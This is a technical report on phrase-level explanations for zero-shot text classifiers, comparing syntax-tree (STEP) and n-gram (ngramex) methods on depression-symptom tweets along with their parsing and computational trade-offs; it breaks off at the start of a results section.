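# Explaining zero-shot text classifiers by phrases: building and checking syntax-tree and n-gram explanations

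## Zero-shot text classifiers and what a phrase can explain about their labels

Text classification means assigning labels to text, such as a topic to a news story, an intent to a customer's message, or a symptom to a post about someone's health. A supervised classifier learns each label from examples that people have labelled by hand. A zero-shot text classifier works without examples for its labels, scoring how well the text fits a description of each label, often just a word or a short phrase. Researchers use zero-shot classifiers when labelled examples are scarce or expensive, or when the list of labels keeps changing.

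A phrase-level explanation lists the phrases in a text that express the label the classifier assigned, where a phrase is any unbroken run of one or more words. If the classifier labels a post "disturbed sleep", the explanation might be "still awake". The question "why this label?" is ambiguous, and how well a phrase can answer it depends on how the classifier arrived at its score.

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) sets out the strict version of the task, in which developers use no labelled data for any of the labels. The paper points out that conventional classifiers store labels as index numbers, so they work the same way whether label 3 means "sports" or "politics". A zero-shot classifier has to rely mostly on what the label means. This makes it more flexible. One of the paper's examples, a report on a plague in Mongolia, can take a topic label such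 as "health", an emotion label, and a label for what the people there need, such as "medical assistance".

### Two ways to score a label

In this report, a label's descriptor is the word or short phrase that stands for it, and the membership score is a number for how well a text fits a descriptor. The work on phrase explanations uses two kinds of model to compute this score.

Embedding models turn text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. To score a descriptor, one computes a vector u for the text and a vector v for the descriptor and takes their cosine similarity:

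cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest models look up a vector for each word and average them. Sentence encoders, such as Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, take the surrounding words into account and output a single vector for the whole text. Both kinds of model process the text and the descriptor separately, and only the resulting vectors are compared.

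Entailment classifiers use a model from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). Yin and colleagues proposed using the text as the premise and turning the label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". They also tried replacing the label in the hypothesis with its dictionary definition. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on existing entailment datasets after merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one "non-entailment" class. The membership score is the model's probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The text and the label pass through the model together, so any word in the text can change how the model processes the hypothesis. The two kinds of score also behave differently on phrases of two or three words, which matters when phrases are themselves the input.

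### From scores to labels

The methods for explaining labels by phrases come from a group at the University of Alberta who wanted to detect symptoms of depression in tweets. Farruque, Goebel and colleagues, in *Explainable Zero-Shot Modelling of Clinical Depression Symptoms from Text*, used the same labelling procedure for both kinds of classifier:

1. Score the tweet against every descriptor of every label.
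2. Sort the descriptors from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Keep the top k descriptors and return the labels they belong to.

Suppose the label "low mood" has the descriptors despondency, gloom and despair, and "disturbed sleep" has insomnia and hypersomnia. For the tweet "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," the made-up scores are 0.61 for insomnia, 0.34 for despair, 0.30 for gloom and less for the others. With k = 1, the classifier returns only disturbed sleep. With k = 3, it also returns low mood, which appears only once because despair and gloom belong to the same label.

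(Anyone implementing this should follow the prose. The published pseudocode, run literally, goes through the whole sorted list before it checks k, and returns every label.)

The rule has no threshold, and some descriptor always ranks highest, so even a tweet about lunch gets a depression symptom unless an earlier step filters it out. A single phrase from a tweet also gets a label, however little it means. The rule favors labels with many descriptors, since each descriptor is another chance at a high score. Farruque and colleagues tried a variant that removes this advantage by averaging a label's descriptor vectors into one "centroid" and comparing the tweet with that. It did worse, scoring 0.37 against 0.47 in one pairing on the accuracy measure described below.

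### The depression tweets

Depression symptoms suit zero-shot methods because the people best qualified to label the data are clinicians, whose time is expensive. The labels came from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which lists nine symptoms of major depressive disorder. Farruque and colleagues started from tweets that a group at the University of Montpellier had already sorted into depressive and non-depressive. They discussed the confusing cases with a clinician and labelled 255 tweets by symptom. One annotator labelled the tweets twice, with a test-retest reliability of 0.85. This measures the annotator's consistency and is little evidence of whether a second clinician would have agreed.

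The descriptors came from the DSM-5, clinical rating scales and SSToT, a lexicon of depression language. One of the scales, the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), supplied both short headings and longer descriptions. For disturbed sleep, the DSM-5 descriptors are just "insomnia" and "hypersomnia". The MADRS heading is "reduced sleep", and its descriptions distinguish sleeping for less time from sleeping less deeply. For anhedonia, the DSM-5 descriptors cover lost interest and lost pleasure. The MADRS heading is "inability to feel", and its descriptions include indifference to one's surroundings and a blunted emotional response.

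A further set, named "All", held longer descriptions compiled from several rating scales and the clinician's advice. People don't tweet in the language of any of these sets. Someone who writes that they are still awake at 3 am has used no word from those sleep descriptors, so the classifier has to relate the tweet to them by meaning.

The conference paper reports micro-F1, which pools every label decision and balances missed labels against false ones. The best entailment classifier, Facebook's BART with MADRS headings and k = 1, scored 0.52. The Universal Sentence Encoder with the SSToT lexicon scored 0.51, averaged word vectors trained on depression-related text scored 0.46, and a BERT fine-tuned on the labelled tweets scored 0.33. The baseline of assigning every label to every tweet scores 0.23.

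These results are now outdated, and they called for careful interpretation even when they were new. Each test set held 51 tweets, and the scores are averages over three random splits, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.51 is meaningless. The BERT model was trained on 204 tweets, very few for a task with this many labels. The zero-shot scores are the best in each family from a large grid of models, descriptor sets and values of k, which inflates them somewhat. It is fair to conclude that zero-shot labelling beat supervised learning when there was almost no training data.

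A later paper, *Towards Natural Language Modelling of Clinical Depression* (Farruque, 2023), reports a closer comparison between a zero-shot classifier and a supervised one. It used 539 tweets with labels from four annotators, two of them clinical experts, and its supervised baseline started from a version of BERT adapted to mental-health text. On held-out data, the supervised model scored higher on weighted F1 (0.51 to 0.49), which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, but lower on macro-F1 (0.31 to 0.42), which counts every label equally. This is probably because the supervised model had learned the common symptoms but had too few examples of the rare ones, whereas a descriptor for a rare symptom takes no more effort to write than one for a common symptom.

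The best settings had also changed, and BART now did best with the "All" descriptors and k = 6. Farruque acknowledged that a larger test set is needed to determine which combination is best. The choice of descriptors affects explanations because changing the descriptors changes the classifier, and a phrase that fits "reduced sleep" may not fit "insomnia" equally well.

### How zero-shot classification is done now

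Cosine similarity and entailment are still in use, but neither leads. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets covering topic, sentiment, intent and emotion, with no training on the tasks themselves. The best of each family did as follows:

| Family | How it scores a label | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerankers | Relevance of the label description to the text, as if ranking search results | 0.72 |
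| Instruction-tuned language models, up to 12 billion parameters | Probability of each option as the next token | 0.67 |
| Embedding models | Cosine similarity | 0.62 |
| Entailment classifiers | Entailment score | 0.60 |

The BART model from the depression work scored 0.51, well behind the best of its own family. Emotion was clearly the hardest category, and no model averaged above 0.51 on it. Depression symptoms seem closer to emotions than to news topics, so I don't expect the headline figures to hold for them. Aarab also left out models above 12 billion parameters, so the benchmark doesn't cover the strongest language models.

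A newer kind of model lets the user supply the answer options in words with each query. Given a text, a question and those options, it returns a probability for each option without generating any text. The company TypeSafe announced one such model, Jev, in September 2026, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) notes that many open imitations have followed. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places these models in the same line as the entailment classifiers. Across the 87 tasks in its benchmark that do not involve acting in an environment, Jev was right 72.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a large reasoning model, reached 81.1%, at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model.

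Jev accepts up to 255 options, each with its own description. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy at 89.5% on a set of 151 intents. It scored 58.5% on a six-way emotion dataset, though the labels in that dataset come from hashtags and are noisy.

The old division between families of classifiers has blurred. Rastogi found that, on the kinds of data it was trained on, a small component that scores options by cosine similarity was as accurate as a more elaborate one with about fifty times as many parameters. But this component compares vectors computed after the model has processed the text, question and options together, which is different from comparing vectors made separately.

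Comparing a phrase's score with the whole text's score only makes sense if both are scored against the same list of options. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines the model's output as a probability distribution over the options the caller supplied. Those probabilities sum to one, so adding an option can lower the scores of all the others. With an ordinary embedding model, adding a descriptor doesn't change the existing scores.

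Zero-shot classifiers have become more accurate, but their decisions still need explaining. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) points out that these models return probabilities with no written reason, and that people may trust such numbers too easily. The same design also makes the models quick to probe, and Delaunay could run 512 altered versions of an input in one to three seconds.

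### Three questions about a phrase

Someone who asks for an explanation of the label "disturbed sleep" on the tweet "It's 3 am, and I am still awake" might want to know which phrases express the label, which ones the classifier relied on, or which ones a human reader would cite.

The Alberta group set out to find phrases that express the same symptom as the whole tweet, as described in *STEP-EZ*, a longer preprint of the same work (Farruque, Goebel and colleagues, 2021). Their main method, STEP, takes phrases from the tweet's syntax tree, gives each one to the classifier alone, and keeps those that get the same label as the tweet. "Still awake" would probably pass. A phrase like "and I am" might sometimes pass too, because the classifier gives every phrase one of a limited number of labels.

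What the classifier relied on is a matter of cause and effect: would the score for "disturbed sleep" have been different without "still awake" in the tweet? Scoring "still awake" alone does not settle this, since it runs the classifier on a new two-word text. How far apart the two questions lie depends on the model. If an embedding model represents a tweet as the average of its n word vectors w₁, …, wₙ, then its similarity to a descriptor v is

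cos(u, v) = (w₁ · v + … + wₙ · v) / (n ‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each word adds its own term to the numerator, regardless of the other words, and only the length of u depends on the whole tweet. In such a model, the phrases that express the label are roughly the phrases that produced it. This is not guaranteed for sentence encoders and entailment classifiers. For example, the phrase "sleep badly" expresses disturbed sleep, but a good classifier should treat "nobody could say I sleep badly" as a denial of it.

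A human reader might cite something different again. A clinician might insist on the whole tweet, because only the combination of being awake and the time, 3 am, suggests a problem. When the classifier is wrong, as it often was with these tweets, a careful reader may find nothing to cite. Some phrase still raised the score, and anyone trying to fix the classifier needs to know which one.

Three standard terms describe the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier relied on. Plausibility is how well it agrees with the phrases people would choose. Stability is how little it changes after a change that should not matter, such as a rewording that keeps the text's meaning.

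Stability doesn't exactly fit any of the three questions, but it limits how reliable any answer can be. Testing it requires inputs on which the classifier behaves similarly, because an explanation should change if the prediction does. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) makes this condition explicit. Some researchers treat stability as a sign of faithfulness, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) does with consistency under small changes to the input. This inference is weak, because a method that always returned the first three words of a tweet would be stable under most rewordings but reveal nothing about the classifier.

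Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary by task or model. Plausibility is easier to check, since one can ask people, so researchers may be tempted to measure it instead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

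## Finding phrases with a syntax tree

STEP gets its candidate phrases from a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases, from the whole sentence down to single words. *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the verb phrase "scheduled for delivery in late 1991", which contains the prepositional phrase "in late 1991", which contains the noun phrase "late 1991". The parser outputs a tree in which each node covers one phrase and has a grammatical category, such as S for a sentence or clause, NP for a noun phrase or VP for a verb phrase.

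Most parsers learn from the Penn Treebank, a collection of financial news with manually labelled trees. A common design is the chart parser, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, take as their starting point. It computes a score s(i, j, c) for treating the words from position i to position j as a phrase of category c. The score of a whole tree T is the sum over its phrases,

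s(T) = Σ s(i, j, c)

and an algorithm called CKY finds the tree with the highest total. Any two phrases in a tree are either separate or one inside the other. They never partly overlap, so choosing one way of dividing the sentence rules out many other phrases.

### The algorithm, line by line

As Farruque and colleagues published it, STEP works like this:

1. Parse the text into a syntax tree.
2. Run the zero-shot classifier on the whole text and record its top label, meaning the label of the highest-scoring descriptor.
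3. Visit the nodes of the tree breadth-first and from left to right: the root, then its children, then their children.
4. At each node, join the words beneath it into a phrase, run the classifier on that phrase alone, and record the phrase's top label.
5. If the phrase has the same label as the text, store it with its membership score.
6. After the last node, sort the stored phrases from the highest score to the lowest and return them.

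The score in step 5 is the phrase's score against the descriptor that best matches the whole text, even if the phrase itself best matches a different descriptor of the same label. Suppose a tweet best matches "insomnia" and its phrase "in bed all day" best matches "hypersomnia". Both descriptors belong to disturbed sleep, so the phrase is kept, but it is ranked by its score against "insomnia", which may be low.

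The procedure explains one label. Farruque and colleagues remark that one could repeat it for each label of a text that has several. The comparison in step 5 would then need adjusting, because if every phrase keeps only its top label, even the whole text fails to match its own second label. Accepting a phrase when the label is among its top k labels would fix this, but would also let more phrases through.

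### Why use syntax at all?

The preprint by Farruque and colleagues draws on Noam Chomsky's generative theory in linguistics. As they summarize it, people understand a sentence by combining its words on at least two levels, syntactic and semantic. Explaining a sentence means understanding how its meaning is put together, so they want the explanation to follow the syntax. They cite a 2012 chapter on the neurobiology of sentence comprehension for this.

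This argument is about people and doesn't apply to every classifier. A model that averages word vectors gives a tweet the same score in any word order, so syntax can't have influenced the label. For such a model, the tree only helps the reader, by keeping out fragments like "and I am". *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) also uses parse trees to explain classifiers, but for a more modest reason. Chen and Jordan expect people to reject arbitrary combinations of words as interpretations, and a parse tree provides combinations that people can interpret.

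A little evidence suggests that grammatical units bring explanations closer to human judgement. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) describes an experiment that measured the importance of words by removing them from the text. Removing whole grammatical units instead of single words raised the rank correlation with one annotator's ratings from 0.31 to 0.66. However, the experiment removed phrases, whereas STEP scores each phrase on its own. The paper also draws no strong conclusion from the result, because it is hard to say what the right answer for a phrase would be.

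### A worked example: "No one understands me"

Farruque and colleagues print STEP's top two phrases for this tweet, which their classifier, the Universal Sentence Encoder with the SSToT lexicon, labelled as feeling worthless. The first is "No one" and the second is the whole tweet. A parser would normally produce this tree:

```
S: No one understands me
├── NP: No one
│   ├── No
│   └── one
└── VP: understands me
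    ├── understands
    └── NP: me
        └── me
```

The tree has seven distinct phrases because the two nodes for "me" cover the same word. The table lists them in the order STEP visits them. All the scores are invented and chosen so that the top two agree with the published ones.

| Visit | Phrase | Score for worthlessness (invented) | Best score for any other label (invented) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
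| 1 | No one understands me | 0.46 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 2 | No one | 0.52 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 3 | understands me | 0.24 | 0.29 | No |
| 4 | No | 0.21 | 0.26 | No |
| 5 | one | 0.17 | 0.19 | No |
| 6 | understands | 0.15 | 0.22 | No |
| 7 | me | 0.28 | 0.25 | Yes |

After sorting, STEP returns "No one" (0.52), "No one understands me" (0.46) and "me" (0.28).

The phrase "understands me" leaves out the negation, so on its own it means the opposite of the complaint. In the table, STEP drops it only because another symptom happened to score 0.29. If that score had been 0.23, STEP would have listed "understands me" as a reason for the label, and nothing in the algorithm would have caught the mistake. STEP does make this kind of mistake with "me", which it keeps by a margin of 0.03 although the word expresses no symptom.

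The phrase "No one" is similarly flawed because it keeps the negation but drops what is being denied, so a reader who hasn't seen the tweet would learn little from it. The two halves of the sentence express the complaint only together, and the root is the only node that contains both.

The root always matches, because at that node STEP compares the label of the whole text with itself. STEP therefore always returns at least the whole text. If no smaller phrase gets the same label, it returns only the tweet, and the reader learns nothing new. Always including the whole text also affects the Explanation Index, the Alberta group's score for rewarding several short phrases.

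The group's other printed example is "I feel like utter shit", with the same label. Its top two phrases are "feel like utter shit" and "shit". The root must be further down this list, so the single word scored higher than the full sentence. The second phrase is also part of the first. Nested phrases like these share words, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

### How many phrases the classifier has to score

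Suppose every branching node has exactly two children. Building the tree from m separate words then takes m − 1 joins, because each join reduces the number of pieces by one. Each join creates one new phrase, so with the m single words there are

m + (m − 1) = 2m − 1

distinct phrases. For the four-word tweet this gives seven, as in the table. The number of all unbroken phrases, ignoring syntax, is m(m + 1)/2, which for the same tweet is ten.

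| Words in the text | Phrases in a binary tree | All unbroken phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 39 | 210 |
| 50 | 99 | 1,275 |

Real trees often have fewer phrases, because a node can have three or more children. The Berkeley Neural Parser, for example, returns such trees when run through the software library spaCy, as described in *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025). The number of phrases is m plus the number of branching nodes, and this total is at most 2m − 1. The bound is still a good guide. In a sample of Reddit posts that Yang and colleagues annotated, the average sentence had 22.0 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and 20.4 larger constituents, or about 42 nodes including some repeats, compared with a bound of 43.

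Flatter trees save some work but leave out some phrases. In "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," a parser that follows Penn Treebank conventions may well put "am", "still" and "awake" side by side under one verb phrase. A person would probably pick "still awake", but that phrase is then not a node, so STEP can only return "am still awake" or "awake".

The classifier has to score every phrase against every descriptor, and the amount of computation depends on the type of classifier. Suppose a 20-word tweet has 39 phrases in its syntax tree and there are 30 descriptors. An embedding model encodes each descriptor and each phrase once, and comparing them then takes little computation. An entailment classifier processes each phrase together with each descriptor, which takes 39 × 30 = 1,170 runs, or 6,300 for all unbroken phrases. A model that accepts the whole list of descriptors in one query needs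 39 calls, or 210 for all unbroken phrases.

So the saving was substantial for the entailment classifiers of 2021, but it matters less with the newer models. At the speed Delaunay measured, all 210 phrases of a 20-word tweet take a few seconds at most. The better reason to use a tree now is that its phrases are easier to read.

Explaining a second label costs little extra, because the scores of each phrase against all descriptors are already there to reuse.

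### Visiting order, early stopping and pruning

STEP visits the nodes breadth-first, but any other order would give the same list, except perhaps for the order of phrases with equal scores. It visits every node, decides whether to keep each phrase using only that phrase's label and the text's label, and sorts the phrases at the end.

Order does matter if the search stops early, for instance at the first match below the root. Breadth-first search then returns a phrase near the top of the tree, which is usually long. On "I feel like utter shit", assuming "I" doesn't match, it would stop at "feel like utter shit" and never reach the one-word explanation. Depth-first search, which finishes one branch before starting the next, would instead favor phrases near the start of the sentence.

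A limit on depth has a similar bias. English sentences tend to branch to the right, so the last words are often deepest in the tree. A search that goes down only two or three levels would miss short phrases near the end.

Pruning means skipping everything below certain nodes. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026), which extracts entities from narratives, explains that pruning below a phrase that doesn't match can miss a shorter phrase inside it that does. For example, "The President Obama from the White House" may not count as an entity, but it contains a shorter phrase that does. The same happens with symptoms. A clause about lying awake and skipping meals might get the label for appetite, and a search that pruned there would never find "lying awake".

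The opposite rule is to prune below a phrase that matches, which keeps only the largest explanations. The root always matches, so it must be exempt or the search would end there. Even with that exemption, the search would miss "shit" under "feel like utter shit". The entity paper assumes that every part of a matching phrase also matches, which would make checking the parts unnecessary. This assumption is plainly wrong for symptoms, because it would make every word of every tweet an explanation.

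A search could also start from single words and move up the tree, stopping at the first match on each branch. This variant finds the shortest phrases but is the most likely to miss a negation higher up. For example, it might return "sleep badly" from "nobody could say I sleep badly". Sentiment analysis has the same problem, and *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) uses constituency phrases partly because a word like "not" inside a phrase can reverse the sentiment. A search can detect the reversal only if it includes that word.

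These shortcuts help little on short posts. A 50-word tweet has at most 99 phrases, so scoring them all and shortening the list afterwards is the sensible default.

### Parsing errors on informal text

The standard measure of a parser is F1 on labelled phrases. A phrase counts as right only if its first word, last word and grammatical category are all correct.

Parsers are close to perfect on news. *High-Accuracy Transition-Based Constituency Parsing* (Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports a record of 96.6 on the Penn Treebank for a single model, and 96.7 for several models combined. Scores are much lower on informal text. Guo and colleagues tested parsers on Yang and colleagues' five-domain collection, which takes its forum sentences from Reddit and its reviews from Amazon. The Berkeley parser scored 86.9 on Reddit and 84.3 on reviews. Guo and colleagues' method, which trains the parser on extra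 trees that a language model helped write, raised these scores to 88.1 and 85.9.

At that level, two or three of the roughly 20 constituents in a typical Reddit sentence will be wrong or missing. Tweets are probably harder to parse, since they are full of hashtags, usernames and emoji and often lack punctuation. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier set of 500 annotated tweets, but it annotates dependencies between pairs of words instead of grouping words into phrases, so it doesn't give a comparable score.

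Cleaning up spelling and slang before parsing may help less than one would hope. Yang and colleagues studied what makes a domain difficult to parse and found that differences in grammatical structure tracked the parsers' performance better than unfamiliar words did.

In 2025 tests, a general language model produced much less accurate trees than a dedicated parser. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, gave GPT-4 five example trees. It scored 73.4 on news and 65.0 across five other domains, while the Berkeley parser scored 95.8 and 87.4. Showing GPT-4 relevant grammar rules and letting it correct its own output raised its news score to 83.5. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

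How much a parsing error hurts STEP depends on its type. Zhang and colleagues sort errors into four groups, and STEP is sensitive to three of them:

| Error | What the parser got wrong | Effect on STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Span | Where a phrase starts or ends | Adds a false candidate and may lose a true one |
| Flatness | Too few levels | Loses candidates |
| Deepness | Too many levels | Adds candidates |
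| Label | The grammatical category | None |

Category errors are harmless because STEP doesn't use the category, so the published F1 scores slightly understate how well parsers work for this purpose. Flatness errors are more serious. If a parser put all four words of "No one understands me" directly under the root, the only candidates would be the whole tweet and its single words, which would exclude "No one", the top explanation in the published example.

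Span errors often occur because the parser attaches a phrase to the wrong part of the sentence. In "I cried about the exam in bed", the phrase "in bed" modifies "cried". A parser that attaches it to "the exam" produces the candidate "the exam in bed" and loses the candidate "about the exam". Yang and colleagues found that attachment errors were a particular problem in literary text, where sentences are more complicated than in news.

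In the thesis, Farruque acknowledges that STEP depends on an accurate syntax tree. Farruque did not experiment extensively with different tree structures, so it is unclear how often parsing errors change the explanations people would see. Some errors will not appear in the explanations, because the classifier rejects the false phrase. One way to test STEP's stability would be to run it with two parsers and compare the results.

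### Posts with several sentences

Farruque also says that the analysis treats each tweet as one sentence, but many tweets contain several, such as "Can't sleep. Work in four hours. No one cares." A parser given this tweet as a single sentence will still return one tree, and some of its phrases may run across the full stops.

Chen and Jordan had longer reviews, so they parsed each sentence separately and joined the trees under an extra root. If STEP did the same, its candidates would be the whole post, each sentence, and the phrases within each sentence. "Can't sleep. Work in four hours." would not be a candidate, although the two sentences together describe the sleep problem better than either does alone. This approach also requires finding where sentences end, which is hard when people leave out punctuation.

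### Repeated phrases and altered words

A node with only one child covers the same words as that child. In the worked example, "me" is both a noun phrase and a word. The published algorithm stores its results in a dictionary keyed by phrase, so the repeats merge. An implementation using a plain list would return "me" twice and overstate the number of explanations.

Unfortunately, the dictionary also merges phrases that are repeated in the text. If someone writes "so tired" at the start of a tweet and again at the end, STEP stores the phrase once and doesn't record which occurrence it refers to. Storing each phrase's start and end positions solves both problems.

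Cutting each phrase out of the original text by position also preserves its spacing. Penn Treebank conventions split "can't" into "ca" and "n't". If the software joins these pieces with spaces, the classifier receives "ca n't sleep", which may score differently from the "can't sleep" that the person wrote. Even the root could then fail to match the original text.

### Evidence that no phrase contains

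Even with a perfect parser, a syntax tree would miss some useful phrases. The tree for "No one understands me" leaves out three of the ten unbroken phrases: "one understands", "one understands me" and "No one understands". Losing the first two doesn't matter, but many people would choose the third, which keeps the negation and most of the meaning. The tree leaves it out because it joins the subject to only part of the verb phrase. No standard tree can contain both "No one understands" and "understands me", because they partly overlap.

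Evidence can also be split between parts of a sentence. The words "3 am" and "awake" are in different clauses of "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," and the smallest node that contains both is the root. STEP can return a phrase from either clause if the classifier gives it the right label, but it can't return both without the words between them.

The parser Bauer and Manning built handles only unbroken phrases. They point to other parsers that allow gaps, but those would not help much here because they join words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and a particle later in the sentence. "3 am" and "awake" are related only by what they imply about the writer's night.

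## Finding phrases with fixed-length n-grams or by search

The Alberta group's second method, ngramex, needs no parser. It divides the text into n-grams, which are phrases of exactly n words, with n fixed. As in STEP, it then labels each phrase alone, keeps those with the same label as the whole text, and sorts them by membership score.

Unlike STEP, ngramex can return an empty list. STEP can always fall back on the root of the tree, which covers the whole text, but the whole text is an n-gram only if it has exactly n words.

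### Partition or sliding window?

Farruque and colleagues write that ngramex partitions the tweet into n-grams, which would put each word in exactly one n-gram. But in their printed results for "I feel like utter shit" with n = 3, the top two phrases, "I feel like" and "feel like utter", share two words.

| Reading | Candidates for n = 3 |
|---|---|
| Strict partition | "I feel like", "utter shit" |
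| Sliding window | "I feel like", "feel like utter", "like utter shit" |

The partition leaves two words over. An implementation must either keep them as a shorter piece or drop them, and dropping them here would lose the most telling word in the tweet. No partition can contain both printed phrases, wherever it starts, so the code almost certainly used a window that moves one word at a time. The other printed example also fits a moving window, since ngramex returned "No one understands" and "one understands me" for "No one understands me".

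Partitioning a text of m words into n-grams gives m/n pieces, rounded up, while a sliding window gives m − n + 1. For 20 words and n = 3, that is 7 pieces against 18. The partition takes less computation, but its pieces depend on where the words happen to fall. "It's 3 am, and I am still awake" happens to split well, into "It's 3 am", "and I am" and "still awake". If the writer starts the tweet with "Ugh, so", the pieces become "Ugh, so it's", "3 am, and", "I am still" and "awake", which splits the best phrase between two pieces.

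When a text is partitioned into n-word pieces, a phrase of ℓ words stays whole at n − ℓ + 1 of the n positions where it could start within a piece. A three-word phrase stays whole in a partition into threes only one time in three. With a sliding window, extra words at the start of the text add a few candidates without changing the others, so the window is the better choice for reimplementing ngramex.

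### Choosing n

Farruque and colleagues used n = 3 because it often scored better on their own Explanation Index. This is a weak reason because, as they admit, the index rewards short phrases even when the phrases make no sense. They also used the index to compare ngramex with STEP, so they had picked ngramex's phrase length for its score on the same index they used to judge it.

If n is too small, words lose their modifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a long negative film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". With n = 1, the classifier would probably label "positive" as positive, so ngramex would discard it and lose the evidence. With n = 3, the whole phrase fits in one n-gram. Very short phrases may also be hard for the classifier. Farruque guesses that word-embedding and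 entailment models had low index scores because some of STEP's phrases are too short for them to represent properly.

If n is too large, the explanation repeats most of the text. A trigram covers three quarters of a four-word tweet, and a tweet with fewer than n words has no n-grams. A wide window can also include two symptoms, and the classifier may then label it with the wrong one.

No single n is right for a whole text, because the useful phrases differ in length. With n = 3, "still awake" can appear only with an extra word, as in "am still awake", and anything longer than three words gets cut. The worst cuts split a negation. "One understands me" is missing the "No" and so means the opposite of the complaint, yet the classifier still labelled it as feeling worthless. On the other tweet, ngramex either dropped "like utter shit" or ranked it below "I feel like" and "feel like utter", neither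 of which expresses a symptom.

Allowing several lengths doesn't solve the problem of boundaries, judging by a related task. Schopf, Klimek and Matthes (2022), in *PatternRank*, studied keyphrase extraction, which means picking the phrases that best summarize a document. They ranked different sets of candidates with the same sentence encoder. One set, from the existing tool KeyBERT, held all n-grams of one to three words. Another held only simple noun phrases, and a third held word sequences matching a broader grammatical pattern, such as a participle and some adjectives followed by nouns. They then compared each method's top five phrases with those that professional indexers had assigned to computer science abstracts:

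| Candidates | F1 on exact phrases | F1 on single words |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams of one to three words | 7.8 | 30.6 |
| Simple noun phrases | 23.9 | 33.3 |
| Broader grammatical pattern | 24.4 | 32.8 |

The n-grams contained almost as many of the right words as the phrases found with grammatical patterns, but they rarely began and ended in the right places. This gap may well be smaller for symptoms. The grammatical patterns mostly pick out noun phrases, which suit technical abstracts, whereas people often describe symptoms with verbs, as in "can't sleep". The general approach would still apply to symptoms, though. A part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, could filter ngramex's candidates without building a full tree.

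Using n-grams of several lengths also takes more computation. A 20-word text has 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 n-grams of one to three words, more than the number of phrases in a binary syntax tree of the same text.

### When n-grams are the better choice

N-grams are the obvious choice for a language without a good parser. They also suit informal posts that parsers handle badly, since extracting n-grams requires only word boundaries.

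Scoring n-grams of a single fixed length takes little compute. A 20-word tweet has 18 trigrams, so an entailment classifier with 30 descriptors takes 540 runs to score them, less than half the number required for a binary tree.

N-grams can also cross grammatical boundaries, which is how ngramex could rank "No one understands" first, a phrase that STEP can't return.

### Searching for a set of phrases

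Both methods test one unbroken phrase at a time from a fixed list. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language*, Swanson, Hsu and Suzgun (2022) searched for sets of phrases instead. They wanted to find out why the writers of Reddit posts were stressed, and to separate causes tied to the topic, such as a breakup, from signs of stress that could appear in any post.

They defined an explanation as a set of phrases that don't overlap, with limits that they call arbitrary:

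- at most three phrases
- at least five tokens in each phrase
- between 20% and 50% of the text in total

Even with these limits, there are far too many sets to try them all. A 100-token post has about 580 million sets of three separate phrases of at least five tokens each, before applying the limit on total length.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous, explores such a space by making many trips through it and learning which early choices tend to turn out well. Each trip here works as follows:

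1. Start with the whole text as one phrase.
2. Remove one token. Removing the first or last token of a phrase shortens it, and removing one from the middle splits it in two. The limits on the number and length of phrases apply throughout.
3. Repeat until no removal is possible or the explanation is down to 20% of the text.
4. Calculate a reward for the phrases that remain, and credit it to every step that led there.

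On later trips, the search favors steps with high rewards but still tries some it has rarely taken. At the end, it returns the explanation with the highest reward among those that take up at most half of the text.

The reward for a set of phrases E is

R(E) = S(E) ± α H(E)

S(E) is the stress classifier's probability of stress, averaged over the phrases. H(E) is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of a second classifier that predicts which forum the post came from. With three forums and natural logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when the classifier is certain of one forum, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when it gives all three equal probability. A minus sign in the reward favors phrases that reveal the topic, which Swanson and colleagues call context-dependent, and a plus sign favors context-independent phrases that could come from any of the forums. The weight α sets how much H(E) affects the reward.

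### Results on 166 Reddit posts

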